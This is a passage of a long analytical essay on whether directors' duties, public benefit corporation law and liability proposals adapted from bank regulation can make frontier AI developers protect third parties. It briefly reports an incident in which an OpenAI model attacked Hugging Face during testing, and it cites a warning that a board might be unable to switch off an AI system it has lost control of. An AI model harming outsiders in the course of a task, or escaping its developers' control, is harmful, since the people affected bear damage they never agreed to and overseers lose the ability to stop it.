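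This suggestion goes further than the evidence. Britain and Delaware both have common law, but only Britain requires directors to have regard to the community. Comparing common-law with civil-law countries can't detect the effect of a difference like that. A better test would be to question the same directors before and after a country rewrote their duties.

The two surveys give some support to the idea that choosing directors matters more than instructing them, because employee representatives judged the cases differently from colleagues with the same duties. But the surveys can't show whether that difference came from holding the role or from the kind of person who gets it.

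### What directors bargained for when they could protect others

A weakness of questionnaires and invented cases is that nobody loses any money. Constituency statutes, which permit directors to consider employees, communities and other groups, offer a test with real money. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines how directors used this permission when they sold their companies. Between 2000 and 2019, such statutes governed 110 sales of sizeable public companies to private equity firms, involving companies from 17 states, and the paper covers all of them. It focuses on private equity buyers because their strong incentives to maximize financial returns often put employees and others at risk.

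The directors usually bargained hard. Shareholders received well over the market price, and executives often obtained extra payments and promises of continued employment. Other groups generally got nothing. A small minority of the contracts included protections for them, but the researchers judged these mostly cosmetic.

This is strong evidence against relying on permission alone, because directors who wanted to help could still have sold to the highest bidder and accepted a slightly lower price in return for an enforceable promise about jobs.

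Defenders of the statutes can reply that many employees and suppliers already had contractual protections, such as severance pay. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) argues in response that the statutes rested on the belief that these contracts were not enough. The defenders' reply would not apply to the hospital anyway, because the hospital has no contract with the developer.

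Directors may also have been unsure what the statutes allowed, or feared that their own state's courts would follow Delaware's Revlon rule and require the best price. Shareholders, who normally have to approve a sale, might have rejected a lower price. Bebchuk and colleagues considered these explanations, and the possibility that business culture favours shareholders, but found directors' incentives more convincing. Executives and directors who own stock gain from a high price, and a town that benefits from a deal can't pay or re-elect them. The statutes also gave the groups they were meant to help no right to enforce them (ProMarket, 2020).

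A more serious objection is that the study covers only boards that agreed to sell. A board that used its discretion under the statute to reject a buyer may have done more for its employees than any contract clause, but the study could not include it because there was no sale contract to examine. The study is therefore better evidence about the terms of sales than about how directors used their discretion overall.

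These results don't carry over directly to public benefit corporations, because Delaware requires their directors to balance interests that constituency statutes only permit directors to consider. But if incentives explain the directors' behaviour, a duty they can satisfy by holding a careful meeting may not change it much. Directors would have to describe the danger to the hospital before voting for the higher price, which some might find uncomfortable.

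### Whether public benefit corporations behave differently

There is much less evidence about public benefit corporations themselves. Their reporting is the easiest thing to check, and it has been poor. In an early count, the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten benefit corporations had produced the public reports their states required. Many of those companies were small and new, so a large listed company would presumably do better. But xAI never published an impact report while it was a benefit corporation, and OpenAI's first annual report on its mission appears to be overdue.

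It is harder to find out whether public benefit corporations treat outsiders any better than other companies do. Founders who choose this form probably care more about outsiders to begin with, so if these companies polluted less, the founders' values might explain the whole difference. Researchers could instead study a company before and after it converts, but whatever persuaded the board to convert may also have changed how the company behaves.

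The stated benefits don't provide a common measure either, and some are goals an ordinary company would also pursue. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, notes that the software company Veeva promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". Vital Farms, which sells eggs, includes "bringing joy to our customers" among its six public benefits.

Researchers could match each public benefit corporation with an ordinary company of similar size in the same industry, then compare them on a problem every company faces, such as workplace injuries or stolen customer data. This might work for insurers or clothing companies, but it would be nearly impossible for frontier AI developers because there are so few of them.

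### Three AI developers under the same financial pressure

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, law professor Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they all end up resolving any tension in favour of financial interest.

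This is because AI is expensive. A developer must keep raising money for computing power whatever its charter requires, and investors expect a return. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque expects stock market listings to further weaken the companies' incentive to put their missions first. But a listing also lets activists buy shares and makes a company more accountable under securities law.

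Plenty of evidence supports this account, but the claim that money always wins is too strong. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a capped-profit business and then removed the cap, and Anthropic abandoned its general commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Yet OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after Lévesque's report came out. Someone could attribute both decisions to the companies' long-term commercial interests, since a dangerous model can be bad for business. But if every release counts as pursuing revenue and every delay as protecting the brand, no decision could count against the theory.

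Similar behaviour also doesn't prove that legal structure has no effect. The three companies compete for the same customers and researchers, which may make them behave alike despite differences in governance. An Anthropic organized like Alphabet might have been less careful than the actual company. The 2023 crisis at OpenAI, which Fried and Reiter treat as a warning, could hardly have happened if investors had chosen the board.

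### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Another court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

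The dispute is relevant to directors' duties because those most at risk were third parties, such as people under surveillance or bystanders whom an autonomous weapon misidentifies as soldiers. OpenAI had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the year before, according to the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda.

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract appeared on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA uses the dispute to test the two companies' governance. OpenAI had the most elaborate arrangements in the industry for protecting a mission, but it did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic did resist, with less elaborate arrangements but a leader willing to risk the business. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

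Goldblatt also argues that the public benefit corporation form has the opposite of its intended effect at OpenAI. Delaware designed the form for businesses that add a public purpose to profit-making, so it protects directors who give up some profit for the public. Because OpenAI started with a public purpose and added profit later, the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission for money. This is a good criticism of the balancing duty, but it has less force for safety and security decisions, where OpenAI's charter excludes stockholders' financial interests.

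Conviction is a plausible explanation for Anthropic's refusal, although comparing two companies can't rule out others. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, so it might have lost staff and customers by giving in. OpenAI may have objected in private. Its mission-only rule may have played no part, because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI treated the Pentagon contract as a safety issue.

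Anthropic's legal form may have made it easier for its leaders to act on their convictions, because the directors didn't need a commercial reason to support them. Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares in February, so its leaders didn't have to worry about a falling share price. If the legal form did help, the wording of a duty may matter most when somebody at the company already wants to be careful. That would fit both the directors in Rose's study, who felt the law prevented them from following their consciences, and those in the constituency statute study, who were allowed to help others but had little reason to.

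If conviction does explain the outcome, that is not very reassuring for the hospital. Chief executives leave, and one who is certain that AI will cure diseases may be just as determined to release a dangerous model early. Goldblatt still thinks legal structure can make failures visible and damaging enough for outsiders to respond. OpenAI's overdue report is a small example, because nobody would have noticed it was missing if California had not made the company promise one.

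### How much a few companies can show

If a strict duty doubled the chance that a board would delay a dangerous release, from 20% to 40%, the effect would be very large. A researcher would still need about 80 release decisions under the strict duty and 80 under an ordinary one to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Because the same leaders and culture shape a company's decisions, 80 releases by OpenAI would also be much weaker evidence than one release by each of 80 companies.

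Researchers can compare OpenAI before and after its October 2025 restructuring, when it adopted the mission-only rule. But its models became far more capable over the following year, and state governments began to investigate and sue it. Those events, rather than the rule, could explain any change in its caution.

A few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. The Pentagon dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI developers always choose money, at least in the short term. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face during testing shows that a strict rule for directors isn't enough to keep outsiders safe. But we can't tell from either case how often the wording of a duty changes a decision.

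Researchers could learn more from even a small number of companies if those companies kept better records. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to make much public. She also thinks that OpenAI's directors, many of whom sit on both boards, would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Minutes could help test that suspicion. If developers recorded the options that directors considered, the harm they expected from each and how each director voted, researchers could see whether boards with different duties ask different questions. The companies could publish these records after two years, when they would be little use to competitors.

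## Proposals to redefine directors' duties

Directors' duties can fail to protect third parties, such as a hospital, in four ways. Directors may not be allowed to put third parties ahead of stockholders, or they may be allowed to but have no incentive to do so. They may have to consider third parties' interests but be free to give them almost no weight. Or the duty may be strict enough, but nobody who cares about the third parties can enforce it. Most reform proposals address only one or two of these problems.

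The most detailed proposals are about banks, and scholars wrote them after the 2008 financial crisis. A large bank's failure can ruin people who never dealt with it, because other banks lose the money they lent it, businesses can't borrow and workers lose their jobs. The bank's shareholders keep the profit if a gamble succeeds but lose only their shares if it fails. *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), an opinion column in West Hawaii Today, compared AI developers to such banks, arguing that their gambles could also leave many other people worse off.

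### Why the share price misleads a bank's directors

In *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), Armour and Gordon accept the usual argument that maximizing shareholder value works well if contracts, lawsuits and regulation make companies pay for the harm they do. They argue that lawsuits don't do this for large banks, because courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses, a bank whose collapse causes a crisis has nothing left to pay with, and the government may rescue it anyway. Regulation works better, but a bank that wants a higher share price may find it cheaper to lobby against strict rules than to obey them.

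They illustrate the problem with a bank worth $1 million. A manager owns half of it, and diversified investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank, which would reduce the value of all the other companies by 10%.

| Expected result | Manager | Diversified investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
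| From the bank | $100,000 gain | $100,000 gain |
| From other companies | None | $1,000,000 loss |
| Total | $100,000 gain | $900,000 loss |

The bank's share price will probably still rise. The investors face the $1 million loss whether or not they own shares in the bank, so they are better off owning some and recovering $100,000. Directors who watch the share price will therefore get no warning that the strategy is bad for most of their own shareholders.

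James McRitchie made a similar argument against Meta and lost, because directors' duties under Delaware law concern only stockholders' interests in that company. Armour and Gordon propose changing the law, but only for financial firms whose failure would damage the whole economy.

### Armour and Gordon's liability rule

The proposal treats executives and controlling shareholders as having a conflict of interest whenever they take such risks. They would have to disclose the danger fully to an independent risk committee of the board. If they hid something, or the committee didn't review the plan properly, and the bank then lost money, the executives and controlling shareholders would have to return what they had gained by taking the risk, including pay in stock.

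The other directors would have to oversee risk with reasonable care. This is much stricter than the Caremark duty, since a careless director would be liable even if she acted in good faith. It would also cover lawful business risks, which Delaware courts leave almost entirely to the board. Directors could not defend themselves just by showing that they obeyed the regulations or did what other banks did. New York's highest court applied a similar standard in 1880, when it held bank directors liable for negligence, partly because so many poor people had entrusted them with their savings. The rule faded after the federal government began insuring deposits in 1933.

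Shareholders would enforce the duty by suing on the bank's behalf after any loss large enough to threaten its stability, even if the bank survived. Armour and Gordon don't trust regulators to enforce it alone. Despite considerable evidence of mismanagement at large British banks, regulators there had brought proceedings against only one executive, who paid a fine of $750,000, about a fifth of one year's earnings.

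Directors would owe nothing if they took reasonable care. Otherwise, they would owe an amount based on their earnings, not on the damage, and insurance could not cover all of it. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of this solution.

### Schwarcz's public governance duty

Schwarcz (2016), in *Misalignment*, proposes that directors owe a duty to the public. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make bank managers behave as investors would want, for example by tying their pay to long-term results. Schwarcz objects that investors can gain from gambles that harm everyone else.

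Under his "public governance duty", a director may not commit the bank to a risk that could bring it down until she has weighed the benefits against the costs, including harm to the public, and decided that the bank should go ahead. She can weigh them as she would in any other decision, or use a formula. The formula needs five quantities:

- *s* is the chance that the project succeeds.
- *G* is what investors gain if it does.
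- *K* is what they lose if it doesn't.
- *f* is the chance that a failed project also brings down the bank.
- *Z* is the harm to the public if the bank collapses.

The project's value to investors is *s* · *G* − (1 − *s*) · *K*, and its cost to the public is (1 − *s*) · *f* · *Z*. In Schwarcz's example, *s* is 80%, *G* is $50 million, *K* is $20 million, *f* is 10% and *Z* is $500 million. The project is worth $36 million to investors and costs the public $10 million, so the bank may go ahead. If *Z* were $1.5 billion, the public cost would be $30 million. That is still less than the investors' gain, but Schwarcz wants a margin of safety, so the directors might be in breach.

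The directors supply most of these figures because they know their business best. The government supplies *Z*, perhaps by estimating what a rescue would cost, since no bank has much reason to study the damage its collapse would do.

Shareholders have no reason to sue over harm that the bank has shifted onto the public, so a government agency would enforce the duty and could go to court to stop a gamble before the bank took it. Private citizens could also sue in the agency's name and keep a share of any money recovered, as Americans already can in cases of fraud against the government. Employees who reported a breach would have legal protection, and directors would have to report any breach they knew about.

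A director would owe nothing for an honest mistake if she had used at least "slight care" or had followed the formula in good faith. Otherwise she would owe up to $250,000 for each decision and would have to pay at least a tenth of any award herself. Schwarcz also suggests that Congress create the duty, because a state that did so might drive companies elsewhere. Schwarcz and Peihani later recommended the idea to the G20 governments in *Addressing Excessive Risk-Taking in the Financial Sector*.

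### What would carry over to AI developers

Both proposals cover only financial firms. Armour and Gordon considered whether their argument applied to nuclear plants and oil wells, but found it weaker there. People who suffer physical harm can sue, so the company pays at least some compensation. Governments also tend to rescue failing banks but to threaten other companies that cause disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government let BP know it might lose its drilling licences, and BP's costs had reached $42.7 billion by the end of 2013.

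AI developers fall somewhere in between. Much of the damage from a cyberattack on banks and power stations would be financial and so hard to recover in court, and $5 trillion in damage would be more than a hundred times what BP paid. But unlike a bank, whose collapse causes the damage, a developer would collapse because of damage its model had already done, which is a problem for both proposals.

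Armour and Gordon's proposal depends on bad risk management hurting a bank long before it hurts the economy, so that shareholders have a loss to sue over. At an AI developer, early failures may harm someone else instead, as OpenAI's harmed Hugging Face. Shareholders will then have nothing to recover unless the incident also costs the developer a great deal.

Schwarcz's proposed duty applies only to risks that could make the company fail. It would cover the $5 trillion disaster in the release example but not a $50 million breach at one hospital. A version for AI would have to refer directly to harm to outsiders.

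His formula also compares a project with doing nothing, not with a safer version of the same project. Suppose releasing the model now is worth $50 billion to investors and would cause outsiders $9.6 billion in expected uncompensated harm. The release passes his test. But a delay would halve that harm and still leave investors with $47.2 billion. The directors should therefore test the choice to release now instead of waiting, which fails because it gains investors $2.8 billion but adds $4.8 billion in expected harm to outsiders. A fair test would also have to count what outsiders gain from an early release, such as better diagnoses.

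Judges would probably find this weighing harder to review at an AI developer than at a bank, which has records of earlier loans and trades to check it against. If the directors estimate that waiting would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the benefit to outsiders falls to about $0.5 billion and the early release passes the test. A court looking for slight care could check whether the board had ordered tests and heard from the most worried expert, but it couldn't determine whose estimate was right. A statute could reduce this problem by having an outside evaluator supply the probability, much as Schwarcz has the government supply *Z*.

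Legislators would also have to decide which companies to cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a statute on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses. A duty on directors fits that approach, and a large developer couldn't avoid it by training a dangerous model with less computing power. But a small company with a dangerous model would not be covered. Armour and Gordon warn that banks may keep themselves just below any fixed size limit, and developers could do the same.

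### Proposals written for AI

Writers on AI have borrowed the institutions of financial regulation more often than these ideas about directors' duties. Those who do write about duties mostly want directors to pay closer attention. Montagnani and Passador (2026) propose a "duty of AI due care" under EU law, which would require directors to understand the technology, anticipate risks and build rule-of-law principles into their oversight. *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues for a stricter oversight standard because new tools will let directors see risks more clearly. Either change could get the testers' report read, but a board that read and understood it could still release the model for the money.

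Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, agrees with Petrin that court decisions against companies help define what their directors must monitor. But Gadinis also concludes that corporate law only sets limits on boards, without specifying what they should do within those limits. Companies mostly write the rules on AI safety themselves, and governments later copy some of them.

### Other ways to change what boards do

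| Design | Fault it mends | Main fault it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armour and Gordon's liability rule | Incentive, enforcement | Shareholders can't sue unless the company loses money |
| Schwarcz's public duty | Permission, weight, enforcement | Directors still profit from the risk |
| Priority for safety in the charter | Permission, weight | Few people can enforce it |
| Directors chosen by a public body | Incentive | The other directors can outvote them |
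| Standing for attorneys general or affected groups | Enforcement | The duty they enforce may be weak |
| Personal liability for named executives | Incentive | It may reward paperwork more than caution |

**A priority for safety in the charter.** OpenAI's charter already requires its directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, and a legislature could require the same of other developers. Leaving it to the companies is less promising. In a review of this debate for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, Matteo Gatti notes that corporate lawyers serve the managers and investors who pay them, so no one involved represents the public. He thinks more specific contracts are the only realistic way to direct companies towards social goals until there is a better way to motivate managers.

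BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* similarly argues that public benefit corporations should have specific, time-bound and quantifiable goals instead of sweeping promises. A charter could, for instance, forbid any release with more than a 0.01% chance of disaster. Someone could then prove a breach without guessing at the directors' motives, but the company would be bound by the number even if it was badly chosen.

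**Directors chosen by a public body.** A director appointed by a government agency doesn't need stockholders' approval to keep her seat. Gatti mentions giving such outside appointees a veto over sensitive matters. Schwarcz suggests a milder version, in which one manager acts as the public's advocate and the others may consider her views but have no new duty themselves.

One American precedent for public directors is discouraging. The law once let the president appoint five of the eighteen directors of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company. These appointees were always a minority of the board, and the White House stopped filling their seats in 2004. The government had to rescue the company in 2008.

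*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would put the independent directors on the board of a new industry body instead. Each developer would have a seat, a government agency would have to approve the independent directors, and the developers' staff would help write the audit rules. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift" at FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but the board can still move away from the public's priorities if the public governors' own interests change.

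A public body's aims may also differ from the hospital's. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for seeking limits on how the military could use its model. If that government could appoint Anthropic's directors, it might choose people who would have agreed to its demands.

**Wider standing.** A legislature could let attorneys general enforce the balancing duty at every public benefit corporation. Attorneys general can demand documents, and voters can remove those who neglect the job. Gatti's list also includes letting affected groups bring derivative suits. Any damages would go to the company, so the hospital would gain more from a court order to improve the filters. But it probably wouldn't hear about a release in time to ask for one, so watchdog groups and the company's own staff would be better placed to act.

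The rewards Schwarcz proposes for private citizens may be too small to attract plaintiffs. If all seven directors of a developer had to pay the maximum, the total would be $1.75 million. A citizen whose case the agency took over would get at most 30%, or $525,000, which is little for taking on a trillion-dollar company. Larger awards would attract more plaintiffs but also more bad lawsuits, and might discourage good people from serving as directors.

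**Personal liability for named executives.** Since 2002 the chief executive and finance chief of an American listed company have had to certify its financial reports. Gadinis points out that Microsoft's detailed report on responsible AI falls outside that system. A legislature could require the chief executive to certify the safety report for each major release, and make them personally liable for knowingly false statements in it. That would discourage lying about the danger, though an executive could still describe the danger accurately and go ahead with the release.

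The size of a penalty matters less than when it applies. A director with $10 million of stock in a $1 trillion developer would lose about $28,000 if the company delayed the release in the example. If lawsuits come only after a disaster, a 0.2% chance of paying a $250,000 penalty has an expected cost of $500, far less than the loss from delay. To outweigh that loss, the penalty has to apply to careless decisions even when no disaster follows.

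Armour and Gordon add that modest penalties can have a disproportionately large effect, because directors dislike risking their own money and the company pays for most of the precautions. By the same reasoning, a director afraid of a penalty might hold back a model that would save lives, since the company would bear the cost and the patients who went without it couldn't sue her.

Sharma (2025) would place the duty on engineers instead of directors, by making AI engineering a profession with a duty to the public, like medicine. Engineers usually learn of a flaw before directors do, and this would give them permission to refuse unsafe work. It would work only if companies couldn't replace them with engineers outside the profession.

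### Whether a board can answer to everyone

Many corporate lawyers, like critics of the public benefit corporation, think that if a board must answer to everyone, no group can hold it to account. Gatti explains that investors can usually hold an ordinary board to account because managers' pay, the threat of takeover and the need to raise capital all push managers towards higher profits. Nobody has created equally strong pressures for public goals.

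This is a strong objection to a duty to balance many interests without specifying how much weight each should get. It has less force against Schwarcz's proposal, where directors have one additional harm to consider, the government puts a figure on it, and an agency can take them to court. A duty not to impose catastrophic risks on outsiders also doesn't require the board to decide what is best for everyone. A narrower duty makes it easier to tell whether directors have complied, but it leaves out more harms, probably including the hospital's $50 million loss.

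### Who gave directors the right to decide

Directors have no public mandate to trade a risk to humanity against a benefit to humanity. OpenAI takes roughly this view in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

But directors already make this trade whenever they approve a dangerous model. Removing their duties to outsiders would leave the decision with the same unelected people and give them less reason to be careful. The better reply is to divide the work, as Schwarcz does. A legislature or regulator could decide how much risk is acceptable and what value to put on a life, and directors would apply those standards to a model they know better than any official. Outsiders would still not have consented to the risk, but at least their representatives would have set the standards.

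### The careful company's disadvantage

A developer that is alone in adopting a strict duty may lose customers, researchers and investors to competitors. Tallarita (2023) argues in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* that investor pressure is especially hard to escape. According to Gatti's review, the argument is that even if someone wrote a perfect charter that kept profit out of safety decisions, investors would prefer companies with vaguer ones. A rival could also hire the careful company's staff and use their knowledge without that company's restrictions, as Microsoft nearly did after OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman.

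A federal duty would solve part of this problem, since it would bind all American rivals and none could escape it by moving to another state. But it wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and it would still be unpopular with investors, who would have good reason to lobby for a weaker version. Armour and Gordon expect fierce lobbying against their own proposal, though they hope diversified investors, who would benefit across all their holdings, would support it.

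### Whether only governments can do the job

Tallarita doubts that any change to corporate governance could be enough. No contract can cover every possible event, so corporate law gives someone the power to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. That power is useless if the company has lost control of its own system, because a board that can dismiss the chief executive may still be unable to turn off the AI. He therefore wants extraordinary legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards. Board Agenda quotes his conclusion that even the most creative governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

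He still thinks good governance can help during the transition, and that its best hope is to make safety profitable. He also wants AI companies to choose directors who see the risks differently from the people building the systems. The board that dismissed Altman included many AI experts, and he thinks its outlook may have been too close to the developers'. The business people who replaced them may have had the same problem.

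Tallarita is probably right about the long run, but the transition is taking a while. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that the White House was reviewing a proposal for an independent regulator of frontier AI modelled on FINRA. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules was detailed about how they would override state laws, but much less so about how to measure danger or who would assess it. According to ARI (2026), which campaigns for federal AI rules, the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier releases in August on criteria it had not specified. Blocking releases this way may stop a dangerous model, but boards can't plan for it without knowing the criteria.

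Even a good regulator would depend on boards for some things. Schwarcz argues that detailed rules lag behind new financial products, while a bank's managers have, or can get, the latest information about them. The same is true of AI models still in testing. Directors also decide how hard their company lobbies. Strine (2025), the former chief justice who wrote the Blue Bell opinion, stresses that outside regulation of AI is important and that letting corporations undermine it is dangerous. A duty to the public that covered lobbying might help governments pass the rules Tallarita wants. OpenAI's mission-only rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying.
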